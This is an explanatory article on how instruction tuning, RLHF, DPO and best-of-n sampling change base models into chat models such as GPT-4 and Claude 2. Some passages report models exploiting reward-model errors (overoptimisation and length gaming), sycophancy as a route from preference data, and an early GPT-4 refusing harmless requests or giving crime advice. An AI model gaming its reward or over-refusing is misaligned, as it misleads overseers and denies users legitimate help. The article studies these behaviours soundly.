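# Instruction Tuning and Preference Alignment of Chat Models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2: What Fine-Tuning Adds to Pre-Training

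## From text predictor to chat assistant

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and Claude 2, which Anthropic released that July, are chat models, large neural networks that reply to a user's text messages. Developers make such a model in two stages. During pre-training, the network learns to predict how text continues, using a collection that includes much of the public web. During fine-tuning, or post-training, it learns from example answers and from judgements about which answers are better. Fine-tuning turns a program that continues documents into one that responds to people. It is harder to establish whether it also adds knowledge or skills that the network lacked, and researchers have studied this question using quite different kinds of evidence.

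### Tokens, prediction and base models

A language model works with tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Each token has a number in a fixed list, which usually has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to Barolo's *From Tokens to Agents* (2026). Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every entry as the next one. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", it might give 8% to "participants" and 6% to "women", with smaller shares for thousands of alternatives. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this step, hundreds of times for a reply of several paragraphs, until it picks a special token that marks the end. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities but not this procedure.

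Pre-training sets the probabilities that the network assigns to possible next tokens. The network processes trillions of tokens and predicts the next one at every position. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's parameters (the billions of numbers, or weights, that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answers. A network whose weights hold some biology can predict the text of a biology textbook far better, so training for prediction also stores knowledge in the weights.

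This stage produces a base model, which, as Verma (2026) puts it in *What Broke & Why*, "continues you" rather than answering. Asked for the capital of France, it may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since quiz questions on the web often come in lists. Given "Explain photosynthesis to a child", it may add "Explain gravity to a child" and "Explain why leaves change colour", as a worksheet for teachers would. Or it may continue as a forum thread, in which the parent adds that the child is six and another user recommends a picture book. It may also give a good explanation, because some web pages have one after such a line. A tuned model explains straight away that plants make their own food in their green leaves, using sunlight, water and air.

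Those continuations are invented, but OpenAI published a very similar real pair in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its announcement of InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of the base model GPT-3. The prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3's published continuation began "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and continued with similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon and took pictures of what they saw. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment research, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern as if the prompt were text "on a random webpage". OpenAI chose the sample to advertise an improvement, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed in this way. It also doesn't show what GPT-3 knew about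 the moon landing, because the continuation never addressed the subject.

### Steering a base model with examples

A base model's only input is its prompt, the text it continues. To get an answer, a user therefore has to write a prompt whose most likely continuation is an answer. For a simple explanation of photosynthesis, the user could write a list of children's questions, each with a short, simple answer, and end with an unanswered question about photosynthesis.

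This is few-shot prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested it systematically. It compared a bare instruction (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), and as many examples as would fit into the model's window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). None of these settings changed the model's weights. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

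Examples of other quiz questions do not contain the answers to the test questions, so most of that seven-point gain presumably came from knowledge already in the weights. A researcher who compares a tuned model with a base model given only the bare question will credit fine-tuning with gains that a better prompt would have produced. Brown and colleagues thought the zero-shot setting was sometimes "unfairly hard". They pointed out that even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash would be unsure what the table should contain.

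The examples work, but it is less clear how. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a way to activate what the model learned in pre-training. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a task from the prompt or recognised one it had seen in training. They also found that few-shot prompts helped little on some tasks, including some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

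A prompt can set a model's general behaviour as well as give it a single task. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) placed 14 fictional conversations, totalling 4,600 words, before the user's request. The conversations, which two of the researchers had written without much planning, were enough to make large base models behave as assistants. Although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, the models often avoided harmful behaviour.

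Anthropic has since built a theory on observations like this in *The persona selection model*. According to the theory, a base model completing a script between a user and an assistant has to simulate the assistant, much as it would simulate a character in a novel. Post-training then refines that character without fundamentally changing it. Anthropic is confident that the theory captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that it is a complete account.

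### The stages in order

Pre-training produces the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but now on prompts paired with good responses, such as a request to explain photosynthesis in simple terms and a clear explanation. According to Barolo, InstructGPT was fine-tuned on roughly 13,000 of these demonstrations; more recent developers often use millions, some of them machine-written. The next stage is preference optimisation, in which people or another model compare answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores new answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the comparisons without a reward model. Recent models also undergo reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in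 which the model attempts a problem and a program checks the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests.

The open recipe in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) has exactly these three steps after pre-training, with DPO as the second. It fairly represents the field now, though not every model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a field that began with the core methods of RLHF and grew to include a broader set of techniques.

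Verma credits each training stage with one contribution: knowledge from pre-training, form from supervised fine-tuning, taste from preference tuning and judgement from reinforcement learning. This scheme is useful, but it assumes much of what needs proof. His reason for the order of the stages is more informative. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time. When he trained a small model to use a search engine, its first queries were all malformed, so every attempt received the same score. Reinforcement learning had nothing to strengthen until a few hundred well-formed examples had taught the model the format.

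### A short chronology

Instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, became a distinct research subject in 2021 with two models, FLAN from Google and T0 from an academic and industrial collaboration. Both learned from existing academic language tasks and could then follow instructions for tasks absent from their training. OpenAI instead used prompts from its customers and human comparisons of model outputs, a technique that dates back at least to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. It had deployed an early InstructGPT by January 2021 and made the InstructGPT models its default a year later, when it published the method. ChatGPT brought the approach to the general public in November 2022. GPT-4 and Claude 2 followed in March and July 2023.

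Neither GPT-4 nor Claude 2 is generally available any more. Anthropic retired Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 on 21 July 2025, according to its *Model deprecations* page. OpenAI removed the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 from its API on 26 March 2026 and, in *Deprecations*, scheduled the June 2023 version for shutdown on 23 October. By mid-November, GPT-4 was no longer on OpenAI's list of pending shutdowns. Both companies now offer models several generations newer. Anthropic's current range includes Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI, which plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, directs its remaining users to the GPT-6 series.

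### Four senses of "contributes"

People who argue about what fine-tuning contributes often make different claims. Four of these need to be kept separate, because evidence for one may not support another.

*New knowledge* means facts that the base model did not have. The clearest example is a chat model's own name and maker, which text written before its release is unlikely to contain. To show that fine-tuning added a fact, researchers must show that the base model could not produce it under a suitable prompt. The TriviaQA scores show that a wrong answer to a bare question is not enough evidence.

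A tuned model has a *new ability* if it can do tasks that the base model could not do with any prompt or number of attempts. To test for this, researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the tuned model still solves more problems than the base model when k is large, that is evidence of new ability, at least for the prompts and number of attempts tested.

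*Easier access to existing ability* covers cases where the base model could already do the task, but only sometimes or only for a user who knew how to write the prompt. OpenAI described this kind of change when it wrote that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. It based this partly on the training's small scale, which was less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pre-training and, in OpenAI's view, left limited room to teach anything new. This is a reason to expect little new ability, but it doesn't prove there was none. Verma measured the effect directly, though at small scale. After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model was more reliable over a slightly narrower range of problems, as accuracy at the first attempt rose by about two points while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

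The line between ability and access is not sharp. A base model that finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts technically has the ability, but no user would recognise it, and a test limited to 64 attempts would almost certainly miss it. Much of the disagreement over reinforcement learning comes from writers drawing this line in different places.

*Changed conduct* is a change in how the model uses the knowledge and ability it already has: its tone and length, what it refuses, and whether it admits uncertainty. Typical behaviour matters here, not the base model's best attempt, so the useful evidence is human ratings, refusal rates, and comparisons of stated confidence with accuracy. Conduct can also change for the worse. In its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI reported that the base model's confidence matched its accuracy well and that post-training weakened the match. Changed conduct can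 also be hard to distinguish from imitation. Askell and colleagues worried that a prompted model would seem honest without having an accurate account of its abilities, and might imply, for example, that it could book a flight.

In the photosynthesis example, the biology most likely comes from pre-training. Fine-tuning makes it easier to access, so a plain request is enough to bring it out. The simple words and friendly tone are mostly conduct. A rater who prefers the tuned model's answer is reacting to the knowledge, the easier access and the conduct together.

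### Why commercial models are hard to study

The obvious way to measure what fine-tuning adds is to give a model the same tests before and after it. Almost nobody outside OpenAI could do this for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives one central result, that the base and tuned versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, but omits the model's size, data and training method. A few outsiders did use the base model. In *Impressions from base-GPT-4*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the person asking noted that OpenAI granted access "very selectively for research purposes", and a user who had access was still waiting for permission to share what the model wrote. Anthropic's list of current and former models includes no base version of Claude.

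The tuned versions are now unavailable too, because they have been retired. Anthropic acknowledges that this deprives researchers of models they need for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models public again at some point, but for now nobody outside the company can rerun a test of Claude 2 through its service.

Outsiders have mostly studied models whose developers publish the weights from before and after tuning. For example, Barolo ran both versions of Ministral 3, a model with three billion parameters, on a personal installation. The base version treated a question as text to extend, while the tuned version answered it. Such studies allow controls that are impossible with GPT-4, but their findings come from other networks, usually smaller ones with different training data, so applying them to GPT-4 or Claude 2 requires inference.

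Even a published base model may already have been trained on problems like those later used to test it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* discloses that OpenAI included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's pre-training data. The balance between pre-training and post-training has also changed. Anthropic says that the scale of post-training increased substantially during 2025 and expects the increase to continue. Findings about a model whose fine-tuning was a few percent of the work may not hold for a model whose fine-tuning was a large share.

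## What the training objectives do and what they permit

Fine-tuning adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss or raise a reward. The definition of that loss or reward shows what a perfectly successful training run would produce, and so what each stage could in principle add to a base model. This evidence applies to GPT-4 and Claude 2 as much as to open models, provided that their developers used the standard objectives. It is limited because real training runs only approximate the ideal.

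### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pre-training. At each position, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Suppose a training example answers a request to explain photosynthesis with "Plants make their own food". If the model gives "Plants" a probability of 0.02, the loss for that token is 3.91. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69, and it would reach zero only at a probability of 1. The loss for the whole answer is the average over its tokens.

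The probabilities of all tokens sum to one, so "Plants" can become more likely only if other tokens become less likely, such as the "Explain" that would begin another line of a worksheet. Each update raises the network's raw score for the right token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's current probability, so the correction is strongest when the model gave the right token a low probability. In this example, 1 − p falls from 0.98 at the start to 0.5 at the end.

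Two practical details adapt this loss to conversation. The first is the chat template, a fixed layout that wraps every message in special tokens. These tokens mark where each turn begins and ends and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant, or the "system", which holds the developer's instructions. When someone uses the finished model, the software ends the prompt with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the most likely continuation is a reply. A base model typically has special tokens only for the beginning and end of a text and for padding, according to Lambert, so fine-tuning has to teach it what the turn markers mean. Fine-tuning also has to teach the model to stop by producing the marker that closes its turn.

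The training program also masks the prompt, leaving its tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write answers rather than to predict what users will ask. In a conversation with several turns, some developers include only the assistant's last reply in the loss, and others include all of its replies.

Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to the weights. Lambert gives the example of OLMo 2, an open model whose peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was 30 times smaller in supervised fine-tuning than in pre-training. These small changes can still transform behaviour quickly. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a base model with one billion parameters at first rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers. After a few hundred updates on human-written examples, it gives concise answers and then stops.

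The cross-entropy loss does not limit the model to what it could already do. If an example answer contains a fact that was absent from the pre-training data, training raises the probability of the tokens that state it, as it does for any others. With enough repetition, a model can learn to produce almost any sentence after a given prompt. A low loss does not show whether the model has only memorised the sentence or has learned the fact in a form it can use elsewhere.

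### From comparisons to a score

Someone has to write the answers for supervised fine-tuning. It is often easier to judge which of two answers is better, and a reward model converts such judgements into scores. The usual method rests on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a positive strength s, and that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). If the strength is written as exp(r), where the score r can be any number, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives:

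P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, σ, of the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the judge prefers A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a copy of the language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They then train it on the comparisons with the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the preferred answer has the higher score. If the preferred answer scores 1 higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. The calculation is the same whether the preferences come from people or, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from a model that follows written principles.

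This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the loss, so the comparisons cannot show whether the best available answer is good. They also don't record why a judge preferred an answer. A judge may have valued its accuracy, its length or its agreement with the judge's own opinion (one route to sycophancy), and all of these affect the score. The scores also hide disagreement between judges. If 60% of judges prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, the fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, the same as if every judge had the same slight preference for the short one.

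### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The next stage trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Most early work on RLHF used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general algorithm for reinforcement learning. A round of training goes as follows:

1. *Sample.* The software draws a prompt from a collection, and the current model writes an answer to it.
2. *Score.* The reward model gives the answer a score, r.
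3. *Penalise drift.* A frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning, computes how probable the same answer was before this stage began. The software subtracts β × log(p/p₀) from the score, where p is the answer's probability under the current model, p₀ is its probability under the frozen copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty.
4. *Update.* The algorithm changes the weights so that answers with a better result than expected become more probable and the others less so.

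The average of log(p/p₀) over the current model's own answers is the KL divergence between the two models. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

PPO needs an extra network to estimate the expected reward at each token. It also limits the size of each step. Once a token has become, say, 20% more probable than it was when the model wrote the answer, PPO stops raising its probability until the next round of sampling. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer related method widely used for reasoning models, doesn't need the extra network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

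According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is meant to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to prevent the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Lambert notes that many developers have switched the penalty off for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

### The ideal solution

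For a given prompt, the training tries to maximise the average of r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the answers y that the model gives. This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by β and writing r(y)/β as log exp(r(y)/β) turns the quantity inside the average into:

−log( p(y) / (p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) )

The product p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to one over all answers. Let Z be their sum, and let q(y) be the product divided by Z. The average then equals log Z minus the KL divergence of p from q. Z does not depend on the tuned model, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible p is therefore q itself:

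p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The ideal tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(reward/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

Take a model that has only three possible answers to the request to explain photosynthesis to a child. The numbers are invented.

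| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary definition | 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Accurate but dense paragraph | 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Plain explanation | 3 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

At β = 1, the products are 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 2.38, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.40 to 1.55, but the KL divergence also rises from 0 to about 0.68 nats. Halving β raises the average reward to 2.74 and the divergence to 2.37 nats.

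Because of the penalty, the model does not always give the plain explanation. At β = 1, that answer receives a reward of 3 points but has become 8.4 times as probable as it was, so the penalty subtracts 2.13 points and leaves 0.87. The definition receives no reward, but it has become less probable, so the penalty term adds 0.87 points. All three answers now have the same net score, and changing their probabilities further would not raise the average.

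A low β also magnifies small preferences. Suppose the short and long answers in the earlier example start out equally probable, and judges prefer the short one 60 to 40. At β = 0.1, the ideal model gives the short answer 58 times as often as the long one. Training of this kind pushes the model towards the majority's taste instead of reproducing the spread of opinion among the judges.

Under this formula, fine-tuning only reweights answers that the starting model could already give. In the example, the starting model gave the plain explanation in one attempt in 20, and fine-tuning made it the usual reply. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, and one that is nearly impossible stays rare unless its reward is very large compared with β. If the table had a fourth answer, a brilliant one with a reward of 5 and a starting probability of one in a billion, fine-tuning would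 raise its probability to about one in 16 million at β = 1 and about one in a million at β = 0.5. A model that always gave this answer would have a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the starting model.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The restriction to reweighting is weaker than it looks, even in theory. Developers may lower β or remove the penalty, and they may repeat the procedure with the tuned model as the new starting point. Two ideal rounds at β = 1 multiply each starting probability by exp(r) twice, which gives the same result as one round at β = 0.5. After enough rounds, the penalty does almost nothing to keep the model close to the original one.

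The formula also concerns whole answers, whose probabilities are products of many token probabilities. If a model gives each token in a 50-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a thousand trillion. Raising each token's probability to 0.8 makes the answer about 16 billion times more probable, although no single token was unlikely to begin with. In this case, too, it is hard to distinguish a new ability from easier access to an existing one.

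The most important departure from the formula is that training changes weights the network uses for every prompt, rather than setting the probability of each answer separately. An update that improves one answer therefore also alters replies to questions that never occurred in training, which the formula doesn't cover. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to follow directions through city streets with instructions such as "north" and "east", and were then tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of individual steps on the test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%. The model was already right four times out of five, so the gain doesn't prove that it acquired a new ability, but it goes beyond reweighting answers that earned a reward.

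The formula also leaves out a practical limit, which Verma ran into with his malformed search queries. A run that samples a few dozen answers to each prompt will almost never produce a one-in-a-million answer, and so cannot reward it. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because a person or a stronger model supplies the answer, so in principle it is the more direct way to put new content into a model.

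Supervised fine-tuning may also damage the model's existing abilities more than reinforcement learning does. Minimising the supervised loss makes the model cover everything in the example data, however far that is from its current behaviour, while reinforcement learning adjusts answers that the model already gives. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who trained models on a new task with both methods and measured how much they forgot of earlier ones. Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the starting model (R² = 0.96), and reinforcement learning moved the model less for the same gain. It did so because the model trained on its own answers. Penalising bad answers, which supervised fine-tuning does not do, had no discernible effect.

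### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the ideal solution to remove both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Taking the logarithm of the formula and solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z

Any tuned model thus implies a reward, which depends on how much more or less probable it has made each answer. Z is a sum over every possible answer and is impractical to compute, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, Z cancels:

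P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − β log(p(B)/p₀(B)) )

In the table, the logarithm of the change at β = 1 is 2.13 for the plain explanation and −0.87 for the definition. The difference of 3 matches the gap between their rewards.

DPO trains the language model directly on this expression. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the expression gives to the judges' actual choices. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the model's implied rewards rank the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because a version without it could make the model's output degenerate. In their tests, on models with up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and matched or exceeded existing methods at summarising and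 single-turn dialogue.

DPO is much simpler to run than PPO. Lambert describes PPO as using four networks: the model in training, its frozen copy, the reward model and the network that predicts results. DPO needs only the first two, and developers can compute the frozen copy's probabilities in advance. Developers have used DPO or a variant to train well-known systems including Llama 3 Instruct and the Tülu models.

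The DPO loss depends only on the margin between two answers, so it can fall while both become less probable, a weakness that is not obvious from the derivation. If training lowers the probability of the plain explanation from 0.05 to 0.04 and that of the dictionary definition from 0.70 to 0.07, the loss at β = 1 drops from 0.69 to 0.12, even though the preferred answer has become less probable. The lost probability, 0.64, has moved to answers that nobody compared. With unlimited comparisons between all possible answers, the loss would correct this, but real datasets usually contain one pair for each prompt.

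*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes the effect in a narrow application, where a model had to give audio settings in a fixed format. Models trained using DPO with a low β often broke the format. Those trained using GRPO always kept to it, even with no penalty, because each malformed answer they produced during training immediately earned a negative reward.

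### Offline and online training

DPO in its original form is an offline method, which learns from a fixed set of answers, while PPO and GRPO are online methods, which keep generating and scoring new answers from the current model. The clearest comparison is *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an already tuned model, and varied how often the model that wrote the training answers received the latest weights. They trained some models on mathematics problems with checkable solutions and others on ordinary user requests, using a reward model to score the answers to those requests.

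| Method | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO, weights refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| DPO, weights refreshed every update | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Fresh answers evidently mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Refreshes could be fairly infrequent, and on the mathematics task even one every 100 updates worked as well as continuous refreshing. This makes training more efficient, because many machines can write answers in parallel without waiting for new weights. The chat results deserve more caution than the mathematics results, because GPT-4o judged the win rates and the models had learned to write longer answers, which the reward model scored higher. AlpacaEval does correct for length, however. Training only on user requests also lowered the model's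 mathematics score from 47.4% to 35.0%.

It is not obvious why online methods outperform offline ones when both learn preferences from the same comparisons, since a reward model trained on a dataset cannot contain more information than the dataset does. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, using small models and a large reward model in place of human judges. They found that repeated rounds of DPO on fresh answers still beat a single offline round, and they traced much of the advantage to the separate reward model, which predicted preferences more accurately than the one implied by DPO. Fresh answers do not fully explain the advantage, because offline training with preference probabilities estimated by a separate model gave results comparable to repeated DPO and took about 42% less time.

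*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) argues that, for many tasks, recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, so a simple reward model can be learned from limited data and then used to narrow the search for a good language model. The theoretical analysis in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), supported by experiments on small models, finds that either approach can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the language model is less able to represent the truth.

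The ranking of algorithms also depends on model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared algorithms, including 20 variants of DPO, under identical conditions. An algorithm related to GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but the order of the methods changed between three and seven billion. Lambert considers DPO slightly behind online methods and the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data. The gaps that Lanchantin and colleagues measured seem too large to call slight, at least when DPO trains on a fixed set of answers. In theory, however, DPO and KL-penalised reinforcement learning have the same optimal solution. A higher score for online training may therefore only mean that it gets closer to that solution, and is not in itself evidence of new ability.

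### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Because the language model could already give all of these answers, best-of-n is a useful baseline for training. If reinforcement learning does no better than best-of-n with a moderate n, there is little reason to think it has added new abilities. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers, a technique called rejection sampling, so that it gives such answers on the first attempt. Lambert reports that successful versions of this technique have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

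The method shifts the distribution of answers that users see, and the shift has a KL divergence like any other. Rank all answers by score and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n falls near u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, since any of the n answers can be the winner and the other n − 1 must score lower. The average of the logarithm of this density is:

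KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this is 0.64 nats, for n = 1,000 it is 5.9, and for n = 60,000 it is 10. Selection therefore produces little divergence, since multiplying the number of samples by ten adds at most about 2.3 nats.

The formula is exact only if no two answers have the same score. Otherwise it is an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter bounds that depend on the selected answers' original probabilities. In the photosynthesis example, the best of four is the plain explanation 19% of the time, the dense paragraph 57% and the definition 24%. The true divergence is 0.46 nats. As n grows, it approaches 3.0 nats, the divergence that results from always giving an answer whose original probability was 0.05. The formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, grows without limit.

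### Over-optimising the reward

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a language model optimised hard enough against it will exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every intermediate model would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised language models against the proxies, with PPO or best-of-n, and recorded the gold score along the way.

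The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves describe the gold score's change from its starting value:

Best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures the initial benefit of optimisation and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, so the whole gain is lost when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

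Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, presumably because its answers were better to begin with, and it exploited the proxy's errors no more than a smaller one did. The KL penalty kept the model from drifting as far from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty, so the effect resembled ending the training earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

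"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence from the initial model than best-of-n did for a similar improvement. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much two different methods have improved a model, or even how much they have changed it in ways that matter. Some changes shift the model's output probabilities a lot without affecting quality, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour considerably.

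An earlier experiment at Anthropic, which Lambert reproduces, suggests that the same happens with human preferences as with a gold model. The researchers split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then optimised a language model against one of the two reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

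Overoptimization also occurs without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models trained with DPO and similar methods also improve and then deteriorate as they move away from the starting model. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

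Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, and prove that a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Two nats therefore allow an improvement of at most two standard deviations, and eight nats allow at most four. The number of comparisons, M, sets a second limit, which grows roughly with the square root of log M. The lower of the two limits applies, so letting the model drift further than the data can support brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

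Aouad and colleagues tested the second limit with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The best gold score that best-of-n could reach closely followed the predicted curve, which uses the square root of log M (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy). For that proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the data hardly distinguish the two, but they do rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. Either way, returns diminish steeply. When comparisons increase 500-fold, the square root of log M rises by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human judges, or with models whose weights change during the optimisation.

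## What developers have disclosed about GPT-4, Claude 2 and their successors

Almost everything known about how OpenAI trained GPT-4 and how Anthropic trained Claude 2 comes from the companies themselves. Both companies know what they did, so their documents are the best available evidence of the training methods. But they also choose what to publish, often on the day they launch a product, so their descriptions of a method deserve more trust than their claims about how much it achieved.

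### How OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4

In the opening pages of the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI devoted one sentence to fine-tuning, in which it named RLHF as the method. It cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding other details, including the computing power it had used. It disclosed more about fine-tuning in a later section on risks and in the system card, a longer document on risks at the end of the report. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had followed the methods of the InstructGPT paper. Human trainers wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. They also ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model that predicts the average labeller's preference. It then used PPO to optimise GPT-4 against that reward.

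OpenAI shaped GPT-4's behavior partly through its instructions to contractors, such as telling them to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. Where those instructions were incomplete, the tuned model sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused harmless requests or hedged too much. In one published example, an early version of GPT-4 would not tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, because smoking is harmful. A later version warned against smoking and then suggested discount shops and duty-free purchases.

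Other comparisons targeted factual errors. OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and added labelled comparisons to the reward model's training data. For "closed-domain" errors, in which a model misreports material it has been given, GPT-4 produced the comparisons itself. It answered a prompt, listed any invented claims, rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version. If the new version contained no inventions that GPT-4 could find, OpenAI kept the original and the rewrite as a pair, with the rewrite preferred. Otherwise, the process repeated up to five times. This procedure works only if GPT-4 can already recognise some of its own errors when asked to look for them. Training on the pairs encourages the model to avoid such errors in its first answer, which is closer to making an existing ability easier to use than to adding a new one.

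Most of GPT-4's pre-training data cuts off in September 2021, but OpenAI noted in a footnote that both the pre-training and post-training data contain a small amount of later material. If GPT-4 correctly answers a question about an event in 2022, it could therefore have learned the answer at either stage.

### Rule-based reward models

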